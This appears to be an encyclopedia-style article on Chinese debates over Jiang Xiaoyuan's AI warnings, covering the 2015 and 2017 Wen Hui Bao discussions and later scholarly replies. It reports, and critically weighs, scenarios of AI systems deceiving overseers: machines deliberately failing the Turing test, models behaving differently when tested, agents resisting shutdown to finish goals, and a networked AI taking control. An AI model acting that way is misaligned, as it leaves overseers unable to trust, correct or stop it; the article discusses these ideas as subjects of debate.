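# Chinese responses to Jiang Xiaoyuan's warnings about artificial intelligence

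## What Jiang Xiaoyuan warned of, and where the debate took place

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Since at least 2015 he has argued in the Chinese press that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity and that some research should stop at its source. Scientists, engineers, philosophers and commentators in China have disputed this. A few have argued with him in person, and many more have attacked the same thesis without mentioning him. The dispute is over whether machines can surpass people at all, whether anyone should hold research back, and whether a warning like Jiang's is hostile to science.

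The fullest records of the argument appeared in Wen Hui Bao (文汇报), a Shanghai daily newspaper, in April 2015 and July 2017. Both were published years before ChatGPT was released, and the speakers mostly had game-playing programs, face recognition and machine translation in mind when they said "AI".

Much of Jiang's thinking about AI comes from science fiction, which he reads for its arguments. In *善可有恶果，恶可有善因* ("Good can have evil results, evil can have good causes"), Jiang (2012) reviewed a novel by Wang Jinkang in which God turns out to be an extraterrestrial, and discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has met an alien civilisation if any exist. He and his colleague Mu Yunqiu also studied the short stories that the journal Nature prints alongside its research, and had translated a selection by the spring of 2015. In *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will intelligent robots surpass humans?"),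 the reporter Liu Liyuan (2015) wrote that about ten of the stories deal with AI, and that most end absurdly, with an undertone of unease. Jiang told Liu that Western science fiction writers and front-line researchers seem to have an unwritten rule that the writers should question the research and imagine the bad futures it might bring.

The same reading led him to criticize Nature itself. While working through its fiction, he and Mu found an article by Eugene Garfield promoting the impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers. They spent about five years on the subject. In *我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* ("We must not go on kneeling to the impact factor!"), Jiang (2017) told a Wen Hui audience that Nature owed its mythical standing in China partly to shrewd marketing since the 1990s. Ten years earlier, he said, a single Nature paper could earn its author 250,000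 to 300,000 yuan at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities. By the time he debated AI in public, he already had a record of telling Chinese scientists that they revered the wrong things.

### Scientism and its critics

Jiang criticizes scientism (科学主义), the belief that science is the only real knowledge, is always good and can solve every problem. Anti-scientism (反科学主义) is criticism of that belief, and its proponents distinguish it from anti-science (反科学), which is opposition to science itself. In China, critics of scientism, including those like Jiang, face accusations of being anti-science.

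People have long argued over the terms "scientism" and "anti-scientism". Xiao Xianjing (2002), in *概论科学主义与反科学主义*, an overview of the two, described one side that wanted China to promote scientism because Chinese science was still underdeveloped, and another that used the word as a pejorative. Wu Guosheng (2016), in *当代中国的科学传播*, a survey of science communication in China, linked the dispute to people's professions. He found statism, utilitarianism and scientism in the official popularisation of science, which the China Association for Science and Technology leads, and wrote that the people who challenge these tendencies are mainly historians and philosophers of science. Wu taught in a philosophy department, so he was describing a dispute he was part of, but Jiang, a historian of science, fits easily among the challengers.

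Chinese writers on science differed over how close a critic of science is to an enemy of it. The philosopher Liu Huajie gave a July 2010 essay the title *科学不是人* ("Science is not a person"), which also reads in Chinese as an insult. He began by denying that he meant to insult science, and held that science and people are deeply bound up with each other. The e-mail address under his name starts with "antiscience", presumably as a joke at his accusers' expense. Sun Hongxia, Ren Fujun and Ren Rongrong, who all held posts at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, wrote *科学传播及其“他者”*, a 2013 paper on science communication and its "others". They grouped doubt and criticism of science with opposition to it as things that hinder science communication, so Liu's denial would not help him much under their scheme.

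Jiang's own remarks challenge two parts of the belief. Against the idea that science is always good, he said in the 2017 debate that people used to think science and technology infinitely good, but now also have to consider that they bring danger (round-table transcript, *人工智能：边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”*, Wen Hui Bao, 2017). Against the idea that science is the only real knowledge, he cited the physicist Stephen Hawking. In the audience discussion, which Wen Hui Bao (2017) printed a day after the round table, he said *The Grand Design* shows that Hawking came to doubt late in life that science necessarily supplies truth, and held that people have only various pictures of the world, none of them final. The book does contain the "model-dependent realism" that Jiang had in mind, though it is an odd choice of support because it opens by declaring philosophy dead.

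### The two records

Liu Liyuan's article on Jiang's warning ran in Wen Hui Bao on 17 April 2015, headlined with the question of whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". Science and Technology Review (科技导报), a journal read by engineers, reprinted it later that year under a milder title, in a special issue for the World Robot Conference. The journal belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, which Wu later described as the home of official scientism.

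The article is a feature in which Liu quoted three people at length and set their remarks side by side, but they don't debate each other. The three were Jiang; Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance systems at the University of Cincinnati; and Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science at Jiang's university who had trained in computing. Where Li contradicts Jiang, he may never have heard what Jiang said.

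Liu Liyuan also sorted the worries about AI into three levels: harm from misuse and faulty technology; people leaving every decision to computers until life loses its meaning; and, worst, machines that turn bad and hurt people, driven by a consciousness of their own. The scheme is the reporter's, but a reader could easily credit Jiang with it because it comes right after a quotation from him. Jiang's own remarks in the article are nearly all about machines getting out of control.

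The public mood had changed by the time of the second record. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, by three games to none in May 2017. A month later, the investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in The New York Times that the real threats from AI were economic imbalance and a shift in global power. His column prompted a report in Science and Technology Review, *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), whose title describes opinion on the threat as polarized.

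On 8 July 2017 Wen Hui Bao held the 112th of its public lectures, the last in a series on "four unknown frontiers" (space, the polar regions, the deep sea and the internet). More than 300 people came. Wei Hui, a professor of computer science at Fudan University, gave the main talk, on AI twenty years after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Three others then joined him for a round table: Lin Longnian, a neuroscientist at East China Normal University; Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan; and Jiang, who by then headed his university's institute for the history of science and scientific culture. The newspaper printed the round table on 18 July, and Wei's lecture and the audience's questions the next day.

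The round table's headline describes a fierce debate between two humanities scholars, Jiang and Yu, and two natural scientists, Lin and Wei. Yu described the division similarly near the end, saying that scientists are practical and have problems to solve, while he and Jiang had trained in philosophy and the humanities and liked to speculate. But Yu also chaired the discussion and asked most of the questions. He shared Jiang's concern for ethical limits but was less pessimistic. When an engineer in the audience raised the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings will replace organic ones, Yu answered that he trusted future humans not to let their own creation destroy them.

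The printed text was edited, which matters for judging Jiang. Several of his arguments are only two or three sentences long and lack a step that the newspaper may have cut.

### The warning

Jiang told Liu in 2015 that "artificial intelligence and bioengineering" are the two most dangerous things humans are now doing. Two years later, Yu Hai introduced the same idea to the audience as Jiang's image of humanity playing with its two most dangerous fires. Jiang did not explain in either place why he included bioengineering, and his argument is about AI.

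In 2015 Jiang granted that machines were still a very long way from surpassing people, but he rejected the claim that they never would. He said that no theorem proves a created thing cannot exceed its creator, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He also argued that nobody can foresee a technical breakthrough, and that one might come soon. The argument is strong because it assumes very little. If nobody can date the breakthrough, today's distance from it offers little reassurance, and anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to show that the breakthrough is impossible. Li Jie and Wei Hui had reasons for thinking machines much more limited than Jiang supposed, but he had already allowed that they might be much more limited at present. But unpredictability gives no reason to expect the breakthrough either, so Jiang's case for fear depends on how bad it would be and how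 late people would notice.

Jiang repeated forecasts current at the time about how fast AI would advance. The move from weak AI, which handles particular tasks, to strong AI, which has general intelligence at or above the human level, might take decades. Some people predicted that superintelligence would follow within two years, and the longest estimate he knew of was thirty. Humans would begin to lose control at the strong AI stage and would have lost it completely by the time of superintelligence. As an illustration, he used the film *Lucy*, whose heroine's mind grows explosively once she passes a threshold.

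Jiang gave an example from his own computer. He played against a chess program that kept improving by studying strong players' games on the internet, and he had come to lose most of the time. Then he found an old line of play from the Ming dynasty that was not in the online databases, and using it raised his winning rate from under 20 per cent to 70. He thought a programmer could fix the weakness by adding a rule that the program should learn from its opponent after repeated defeats. Jiang said it would be frightening if anyone found a case of a program coming up with such a rule by itself, beyond anything people had set. He added that the matter was rather mysterious and hard evidence was difficult to find.

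This is the closest he came to a fair test of his own fears. Two years later, Wei Hui explained in his lecture that AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself. That goes somewhat beyond copying experts from a database, though people still designed the procedure.

Jiang's deeper worry was that people might not recognise it when a machine first did something of the kind, and might be unable to act by the time the signs were plain. He imagined rebellious machines agreeing among themselves to fail the Turing test on purpose, so as not to put anyone on guard. A machine passes this test if people who converse with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. Jiang repeated the scenario at the round table. It is a sound caution against relying on a single test, but it is no evidence of danger, because a machine that hides its ability and a machine that has none would give the same result, and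 Jiang offered no way to tell them apart.

Jiang also answered those who pictured the threat as a single robot. He recalled that Isaac Asimov had written of a rigid limit on robot intelligence, because a human-shaped robot has limited room inside it and engineers can shrink a computer only so far. Connecting the robot to the internet removes that limit. Jiang argued that the network could itself become an intelligence, with hundreds or thousands of computers under its control. It would not need arms or legs, since it could order products and have them assembled. He took this scenario from the film *Eagle Eye* and the television series *Person of Interest*.

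The engineering point doesn't depend on the films, and it is probably the best point in the 2015 interview. The films and stories support Jiang's warning less than he wanted. Jiang himself said that Western writers follow an unwritten rule to imagine bad outcomes. If they do, the rule already explains why the AI stories in Nature are gloomy, which weakens Liu's reading of them as a sign that the worry has some basis.

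In 2017 Jiang spent more of his time on nearer-term problems. He said that AI experts always respond to fears about unemployment by saying that new technology creates new jobs as it destroys old ones, but that the same experts say AI will be able to take over more than 90 per cent of jobs. He asked whether the new jobs would be among that 90 per cent, and nobody on stage answered. He went on to say that mass unemployment must make society irreversibly unstable and could end with AI destroying humanity, but the printed text contains no explanation of how the unrest would lead to that destruction.

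Jiang did explain the instability, when a personnel manager described a solar panel factory in Hangzhou where robot arms had reduced a workshop's staff from more than 300 to 80. Some say that people without work will be more comfortable or more creative, but Jiang replied that they may also use their unlimited time to store up discontent. He doubted that existing institutions and morals could sustain a society in which most people do not work. He advised local governments not to encourage industrial robots where the only gain was lower cost.

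Jiang accepted the label of technology pessimist and wanted some technologies stopped at their source. But he considered AI one of the disputed technologies that a country now has no choice but to pursue.

An employee of an aerospace company asked Jiang why people and machines should be set against each other when they could evolve together. Jiang had already heard a version of this proposal in which humans merge with machines and become gods. He thought it might be only a gentle way of being eliminated. Once a person's mind is joined to a machine, he said, someone else may be able to steer it. Implanted memories were among the first things that advocates of merging discussed. Because people know themselves through their memories, anyone who received implanted ones might well no longer know who they were.

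## Whether machines can surpass people

Li Jie, the engineer in Liu Liyuan's 2015 article, accepted that AI can learn, but thought that it learns only within its program and improves only in the field people have assigned to it. He said that the core of any AI is software, which does not think for itself because somebody has to write it.

Li's argument is better than the one Jiang answered. Jiang's reply, that no theorem stops a creation from exceeding its creator, answers people who think an imitation must fall short of the original. Li made a narrower point about where a program's abilities come from. Jiang came closest to addressing it with the story of his chess program, but the story supports Li more than Jiang, because when the program kept losing to the old Ming opening, Jiang's own remedy was for a programmer to add a rule.

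Li's argument still has a gap, because programmers write the procedure by which a machine learns but need not know what it will find. Hu (2016), in *To Find The Boundary of Artificial Intelligence*, used AlphaGo to explain this. Programmers used to make a computer carry out their instructions exactly. With deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on data, they set a goal and leave the search to the network, which may find a solution nobody had thought of. *奇点降临* ("The singularity arrives"), a 2016 essay in Science and Technology Review, went further. It defined the singularity as the moment when a program can produce a program stronger than itself, and held that deep learning was near that point or past it. It also called AlphaGo a new species that keeps evolving by itself, which was an overstatement because AlphaGo got better only at Go.

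Li also held that machines cannot have inspiration. Sometimes a single piece of information suddenly makes everything clear to a person, and he thought this came from wisdom and spirit, which he believed nobody can quantify or program. He thought machines could outdo people at typing, translation speed and calculation because those tasks have a fixed goal. He accepted that an AI might beat one person, but thought it unlikely to exceed the wisdom of a whole society.

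In July 2026 Wang Meihua still argued, in *如果AI代替我们来思考* ("If AI thinks in our place") in the overseas edition of People's Daily, that AI is good at summarising and piecing together what people already know but cannot create something out of nothing. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a counterexample. In this system, language models write and revise programs, and automatic tests pick out the best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, or grids, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than required by the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969.

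People chose the problem and wrote the tests, so some of the inspiration may have been human. A new algorithm also cannot show that AlphaEvolve had anything like the flash of insight Li described. But if inspiration means finding something nobody knew, machines can now contribute to it. Mathematicians had been looking for better methods since Strassen's, which also makes the wisdom of the group less reassuring.

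Li's contrast between cleverness and wisdom holds up better, though it may be less reassuring than he thought. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into wisdom (智) and ability (能), and traces much of AI's risk to a mismatch between the two. On that view, the worry is a machine with great ability and little wisdom.

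### The body and the brain

Liu's article also includes an argument from embodiment, which holds that people know much of what they know through having a body and interacting with their surroundings. Liu names no speaker for it, but it fits the views of Chen Zifu, the doctoral student. Walking on two legs is easy for people because their ancestors spent over a million years adapting to gravity, while a robot needs a great deal of computing and a very complex control system to do it. Such knowledge is hard to write down as rules, and according to the article, digital computers cannot go beyond what people can formalise, "at least at present".

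Two-legged robots can now walk and run, and engineers train them to do it instead of writing down everything a walker knows. The argument has since moved from skills to motives. At a 2025 event that Fudan University reported on, a speaker named Rhee cited embodiment to argue against fears of superintelligence, saying that goals come from "a being's lived experience, not abstract programming".

Chen argued that knowledge makes up only part of human intelligence. IBM's Watson had beaten the best American players of a television quiz, yet nobody took it for a complete person. Chen said that people also have feeling and will, which shape their decisions and even what they count as correct, as religious belief does. Chen expected that within thirty-odd years computers would do very well on knowledge, enough to help an ordinary person choose between a fixed deposit and a current account, or pick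 a share. To reach the human level, a machine would have to keep evolving until it became a member of society.

Jiang thought the gap between intelligence and emotion could be bridged. A chat program that can relax a customer must know something about emotion, he said, and a system that grows complex enough may come to have emotions. The first claim is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. In *阐释的偏差* ("The deviation of interpretation"), a paper on AI in films, the Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin (2022) distinguished recognising emotion from having it, giving the example of a robot that recognises happy faces but has never been happy itself.

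Chen also argued that the brain is hard to understand. It has about 100 billion neurons joined by 100 trillion synapses, and scientists did not yet understand the nematode worm, which has 302 neurons. A Google project could match the processing of 100,000 to a million neurons, perhaps less than a cat's intelligence, and nobody could tell whether its algorithm was the one brains use. Brains also avoid unnecessary calculation. A person pouring water from a cup immediately rules out most possible movements, while a robot would calculate whether each is feasible. Chen thought it would take decades, perhaps a century, to work out most of the brain's principles.

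Jiang agreed that people do not understand the brain. He said they call life a miracle because they do not know what happens inside it, and that the same is true of the brain. If nobody knows how a brain produces consciousness, there are no grounds either to expect that an AI will develop it or to promise that it never will. At the 2017 event, the computer scientist Wei Hui said that consciousness emerges from a whole, so the usual scientific method of taking things apart may never explain it.

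Chen's timetable also depends on the assumption that machines must copy the brain to match it. Wei shared this assumption and defended it at the round table. AI researchers used to say that AI could succeed without imitating brains, just as engineers built aircraft only after they gave up imitating birds. Wei answered that the logic-based school had tried this from the 1950s into the 1990s and had failed on complex problems.

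He doubted deep learning for the same reason. The brain has two types of neuron, distributed differently, while the units in a deep network are all alike. The cortex has six layers, while deep networks can easily have a hundred. Brain regions also send each other a great deal of top-down feedback, while the networks he described only pass signals forward. He said that if people insisted on treating deep learning as brain-inspired computing (类脑), which copies the way the brain works, it would fail within a few years because it could not explain the brain. But Lin Longnian, the neuroscientist on the stage, called the layering a step forward and said that brain science knew too little to judge how far the imitation could go.

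Wei may still be right that deep learning explains little about the brain, but the method has since produced the strongest AI systems, including the models behind ChatGPT. The comparison with aircraft therefore looks much better now than it did in 2017. Chen thought neuroscience might need a century, but that delay offers less protection if AI can advance without an understanding of the brain. Some philosophers also deny that there is a barrier in principle. Wang and Ma argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that the known bottlenecks in AI are solvable. They defend the possibility of conscious machines with functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of.

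Late in Liu's article, Chen concedes that it is frightening not to know what knowledge machines will acquire or how they will use it. Human knowledge is sprawling and contains many conflicting values, and nobody can control which values an AI will form from it. This worry is close to Jiang's but doesn't depend on machines rebelling. It assumes only that they will absorb a lot of human knowledge, which is the one thing Chen expected them to do well.

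### Chickens, rabbits and missed forecasts

In his 2017 lecture, Wei based his case on what programs could not do at the time. His example was a puzzle familiar to Chinese schoolchildren, which asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage if the animals have 10 heads and 30 legs in total. With c chickens and r rabbits, c + r = 10 and 2c + 4r = 30, so there are five of each.

Wei said that a computer can solve the equations for a puzzle about rabbits at once, but will certainly break down if given the puzzle in words. He used this to explain why a Chinese program, AI-MATHSX, had scored only 105 out of 150 on that June's university entrance mathematics paper, where many of the questions were in words. The puzzle never mentions that a rabbit has four legs, and Wei thought machines lacked this kind of background knowledge. As another example, he said that if eggs came in unfamiliar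 packaging, he would think of three ways to get them out and choose the safest, but if the box held bolts, he would just pull.

Language models now solve such word problems routinely, so that example no longer holds. Another of Wei's examples is almost as outdated. He imagined giving a deep-learning system the sides of many right-angled triangles. The system adjusts its network until the error is small and can then predict a missing side, but it never arrives at Pythagoras's theorem. Wei called this failure to rise from experience to reason the first defect of AI. Fitting a network to numbers still doesn't produce a theorem, but models developed from the same technique now prove theorems.

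He criticized AlphaGo because each method solved only one problem. Go has a regular, finite board, explicit rules and a large stock of recorded games, and few tasks in life offer all of these. The criticism was fair to AlphaGo but no longer applies to AI in general, since one language model can translate, write programs and do mathematics.

Wei then reviewed seventy years of forecasts. Alan Turing had expected programs to pass his test by 2000. In the 1960s people looked forward to robot secretaries, robot psychotherapists and a computer that could beat chess masters, but only the chess computer had arrived, thirty years late. Japan's 1980s plan for a "fifth-generation" computer that would converse in ordinary language soon collapsed. Researchers of that period also hoped to build a human-scale knowledge base within twenty years, but later admitted this was unrealistic.

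The list is good evidence that AI researchers were too optimistic, and a listener in 2017 had reason to discount the forecasts Jiang repeated. But most of these predictions were wrong about the date, and Jiang's main point was that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will happen. People now use chatbots as secretaries and psychotherapists. Sceptics have been no better at predicting dates. In a column that Language Log's *The Real Threat of AI* excerpted in June 2017, Kai-Fu Lee wrote that machines surpassing or controlling people were situations that "may not arise for hundreds of years, if ever". Within eight years machines could converse fluently and find new algorithms. They have not necessarily surpassed people at everything, but this progress is hard to reconcile with a forecast of hundreds of years.

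Wei summed up his view as an "iceberg rule". Nine-tenths of intelligence is hidden, and researchers should not assume that imitating the visible tenth is enough. This is sensible advice for researchers but a weaker answer to Jiang, because a machine might become dangerous with the visible tenth alone. Wei did not really offer it as an answer to Jiang. He noted that the brain runs on 25 watts, took this as a hint that a more elegant route to AI existed, and wanted people to look for it.

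Wei listed the Turing test as a goal that programs in 2017 could still hardly reach. Mackenzie (2023), in *Surprising Advances in Generative Artificial Intelligence Prompt Amazement*, dated the test's defeat to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which many users believed had both passed the test and made it obsolete. Deng and Zhang, however, argue in *The Possibility of Machine Intelligence* that Turing never claimed a machine that passes must be intelligent. A 2016 essay on the People's Tribune website, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), had already said that weak AI might well pass, and that passing had nothing to do with whether a machine means or feels anything.

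Jiang had imagined hostile machines failing the test on purpose. The chatbots passed it publicly, so this did not happen. His general caution about tests has held up better. Researchers have found that some language models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and sometimes behave differently when tested, though this alone is not evidence of hostile intent.

### Whether a machine needs purposes of its own

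Advances in machine ability would weaken Yuan Wei's argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings* (2021) less than they would weaken the engineers' arguments. Yuan teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. His paper answers Stephen Hawking, Ray Kurzweil and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang. It does not name Jiang, but it is one of the fullest replies to the thesis he defends.

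Yuan starts from historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society produces things shapes the rest of its life. In this theory, people differ from everything else through "practice", the conscious activity by which they change the world, and practice needs a purpose. Marx wrote that the worst architect is better than the best bee because the architect builds the cell in his head before he builds it in wax. Yuan argues that an AI only carries out instructions, and that what looks like learning is an algorithm that people designed. Yuan concludes that an AI has no purposes, cannot invent anything beyond the range of its algorithm, and does not know what it is doing, so AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go.

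Yuan adds that practice works in both directions, since people put their ideas and needs into the things they make and come to understand the world better by making them. He argues that an AI has no needs, not even an animal's hunger, so it has nothing to put into what it makes, and he denies that it gains any real understanding. He concludes that AI is human power in the form of an object, a "machine 2.0", and can neither surpass people in every respect nor rule them. He says that those who fear it will are assuming that AI is a kind of human being.

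Jiang's warning doesn't depend on that assumption. In Yuan's own example, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without knowing what it was doing. AlphaEvolve also counts against the claim about invention, since nobody had given it the new method. It doesn't refute the claim about purposes, because people set the problem, and an algorithm doesn't show what a machine wants, if it wants anything.

But an AI may be dangerous even if its only goals are ones people give it. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI agents "will want to do two things": to survive and to achieve the goals people assign to them (Jin and Qian 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). The usual reasoning is that a system cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid being switched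 off, even if it has no desires or plans of its own. Hinton's speech is also a forecast, but scientists and policymakers from China and elsewhere "nodded gravely" at it, according to Tsinghua CISS (2025), a security research centre in Beijing.

In the second half of his paper, Yuan accepts many of the dangers but attributes them to capitalism. Under that system, he writes, AI will put workers out of jobs, widen the gap between rich and poor, and let a small elite re-engineer itself. It will also make war more dangerous, which he takes to be the real basis of Hawking's fear of extinction. Under socialism, he argues, the whole society owns the machines, displaced workers gain free time instead of losing their livelihoods, and the remaining risks are small and controllable.

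This brings Yuan close to Jiang on unemployment, except that Jiang was talking about China. The solar panel factory with the robot arms was in Hangzhou, and Wei Hui told its personnel manager that Chinese industry might have to bear such "labour pains". Yuan supports his contrast with quotations from Marx but gives no example of a socialist economy re-employing workers whom AI has replaced. Even if he is right about ownership, ownership would only determine who gains from machines that people control, and Jiang was asking whether people could keep control of them.

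Other Chinese scholars have not found Yuan's conclusion obvious. Wang Xingfu, who researches Marxism at Fudan, asks in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of post-human civilisation and the ultimate question of ChatGPT", 2023) whether an AI with human-like consciousness and no bodily limits on memory or endurance would take over people's dominant position. Marxist theory therefore does not dictate Yuan's answer. Yang Qingfeng, also at Fudan, criticises the idea that AI develops continuously in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), arguing that AI breaks with its past when it turns from a tool into an agent. If so, the phrase "machine 2.0" would not fit. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, treats AI as a small part of automation technology, much as Yuan does, but still thinks it might be fatal.

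### The trouble with films

Xu Yingjin's 2022 paper is more relevant to Jiang's sources than to his reasoning, though Xu does not name Jiang or discuss any of the films and series that Jiang used in 2015. Xu argues that the mathematics of AI makes poor cinema, so film-makers turn the machine into a character, and audiences then credit real machines with the character's powers. Films about AI almost never explain how anyone would build the machines they show, whereas a film like *Jurassic Park* at least explains some genetics.

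Xu finds three misconceptions. The first is that AI normally looks like a human being, which Jiang himself had rejected when he argued that a network needs no arms or legs. The second is that an AI could have a god's-eye view of everything and use it to oppress people, like the Red Queen in *Resident Evil* or the computer VIKI in *I, Robot*. This one does bear on Jiang's picture of a network commanding thousands of computers. Xu replies that computing power is not knowledge. He argues that a computer can't work out a missile's path until people give it a theory of aerodynamics, and that people have no agreed theory of morality to give it. He concludes that no AI can go beyond the present upper limit of human wisdom.

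The first part of Xu's argument corrects the idea that connecting enough computers must produce a superior mind. But his conclusion is too strong. It repeats the old claim that a creation cannot exceed its creator, and Jiang's reply to that claim still applies. Xu also criticises VIKI's reasoning that some people must die to save the rest, because it treats people as consumers, leaves out what they produce and ignores ageing populations. He's right about the reasoning, but its flaws would not make a machine that controls the robots any safer.

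The third misconception is that AI can easily talk and empathise with people. Xu wrote that existing technology could hardly produce software that converses as freely as the operating system in *Her*. The paper came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. He maintained his view in *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023), on chat software and self-deception. He argued that ChatGPT combined an old kind of chat program with deep learning, owed its partial success to sheer investment in data, and could reproduce the routines of dialogue without insight into anyone's mind.

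His point about fluent conversation no longer holds. Science and Technology Daily (May 2026) compared Jarvis, the talking assistant in *Iron Man*, with home-control systems based on language models, which it described as understanding vague requests and coordinating hundreds or thousands of devices. The point about feeling is still open, and here the public does seem readier than experts to believe in machines' abilities, as Xu would expect. Lin Zuoquan of Peking University wrote in *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness", 2025) that in some surveys the public generally thinks chatbots are conscious and experts generally think they are not.

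Xu's criticism also applies to Wei Hui, the computer scientist who cited *I, Robot* and *A.I.* at the 2017 round table to explain why research should stop short of consciousness. Xu ends with the reassurance that he can hardly imagine any organisation wanting to develop an automatic weapon wholly outside human control. But Jiang describes people losing control of machines they built for other reasons and noticing too late. He never supposed that anyone would want such a weapon.

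## Whether research should be held back

Lin Longnian, the neuroscientist at the 2017 round table, gave humanity the worst odds of any speaker but was also the most opposed to slowing research. Yu Hai, the chairman, had just said that human society's highest principle is to continue existing, and that AI would violate it if it led to extinction. Lin replied that extinction was not certain, and that there was a 50 per cent chance that humans would wipe out AI and a 50 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humans. Jiang asked why, given those odds, anyone would develop AI now.

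Lin gave no basis for the figure in the round-table transcript, and he may have been half joking. The figure doesn't fit what he told a reporter in the audience discussion, which Wen Hui Bao printed separately. There he said that people had invented weapons of mass destruction and were still here, that earlier species had died out because of their environment rather than their own actions, and that humanity was unlikely to destroy itself. These points offer little reassurance, since people could make the first one only if they had survived, and no earlier species had nuclear weapons or AI to destroy itself with.

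### If China stopped

Lin's main answer to Jiang was that if China did not develop AI, American and British scientists would still speed up their own work. A country whose science stops advancing, he said, can only end up "backward and beaten" (落后挨打), as China was a hundred years ago, or wiped out. "Backward and beaten" is a stock description of China's defeats by foreign powers.

This is a good argument against stopping alone, and it doesn't depend on AI being safe. Even someone who accepted Lin's 50 per cent could say that a Chinese halt would weaken China without reducing the danger. But winning the race would not protect China from the danger Jiang had in mind, because if people lose control of a machine, it hardly matters which country built it. Lin's argument is a reason for countries to stop together, which nobody on the stage proposed.

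Lin also compared AI research with the work of his own laboratory. Neuroscientists kill animals, which he argued would also be evil by Jiang's reasoning, yet the knowledge they gain can save patients with brain disease. The comparison leaves out scale, since an experimenter decides how many animals will die and can stop at any time, whereas Jiang feared a harm that nobody could stop.

In a People's Daily interview translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan, who heads the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, agreed that the fear of falling behind still exists, but said that China is now in the leading group and has a responsibility to explore the way forward. He added that earlier industrial revolutions reached China only after their technologies had matured, so people there don't share the West's memory of how painful the adjustment was. This difference may be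 one reason why a Chinese audience accepts Lin's argument more readily than Jiang's.

### Work that has to be done

Jiang immediately conceded Lin's point that if we don't do it, others will. He recalled that Albert Einstein had promoted the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, by writing to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was working on one. Late in life Einstein signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. In Jiang's account, Einstein had recognised that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had supported it only because he had no choice.

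In *今天让科学做什么* ("What should we let science do today?"), then a new book, Jiang had sorted science and technology into four types. He described two of them to the audience: disputed work that is unnecessary, and disputed work that a country now has to do. He put AI among the work that has to be done, giving military AI as his example. He said the Americans were keenest on it, much as they had once been on the atomic bomb, and that if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit of "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), the programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

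Moments earlier Jiang had said that some technologies must be stopped at the source. The two statements are compatible if he wanted to stop only the unnecessary work. But he had also called AI one of the two most dangerous things humans are doing, so readers of that remark would expect AI to be among the first technologies he wanted stopped. Perhaps he meant that China must pursue AI only where military rivalry compels it to, and should show restraint everywhere else. That would fit his advice on industrial robots, but it would be hard to put into practice because military and civilian AI share most of their methods, chips and researchers.

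Einstein's example also raises a difficulty for Jiang's concession. The German project never came close to a bomb, so the Americans were racing a rival that had made little progress. Einstein could not have known that in 1939. But when the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned it in 1944 and left the Manhattan Project, his colleagues carried on. If rivalry makes a dangerous technology necessary, somebody has to keep checking on the rival and be willing to stop, and Jiang did not suggest how to arrange this.

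China's own bomb programme is an awkward model for reluctance, because Chinese writers also hold it up as a triumph. When China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, its government said it had been left no choice, promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for their abolition. Jiang presumably had this attitude in mind. But Jiao and Sun (2025), in *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, call the programme the most important big-science project in the history of the People's Republic, and use it to argue that a country should catch up independently in fields it must contest. A listener who saw the programme that way would take Jiang's remark as a reason to hurry.

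Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars at Jiang's own university, distrust the nuclear comparison altogether. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), they argue that it hides differences in how AI and nuclear technology work and do harm, and that it encourages people to see relations between China and the United States as a new Cold War and to forget everyone else. Jiang was comparing motives more than technologies, so the first criticism applies only weakly to him. The Cold War criticism applies to him and to Lin, who both pictured a contest between a few states.

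In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that humans must stay in charge of military AI and warned of technology running out of control. In an interview on military AI that month, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University called for international red lines and said language models were too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons (Yang 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). Both men were criticizing the United States, so their remarks are weak evidence of restraint in China.

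### The tiger

Jiang then turned to Wei Hui, the computer scientist, who had noted on one of his slides that the law cannot assign guilt when a driverless car has an accident. Jiang asked what Wei could do about the harm, since he could see it. Wei said that researchers still had only a shallow understanding of these harms, so they would keep advancing the technology. Jiang asked whether he saw no problem with that, and Wei agreed that there was one.

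He gave the example of a driverless car whose camera can mistake other red and green things in the street for traffic lights. An engineer might instead put every traffic light online, so that the car can look up the signal at the crossing ahead. In theory this works perfectly, but anyone who hacks the site can change the signals and cause a crash. Wei said the designer would want to try it anyway, because it was new.

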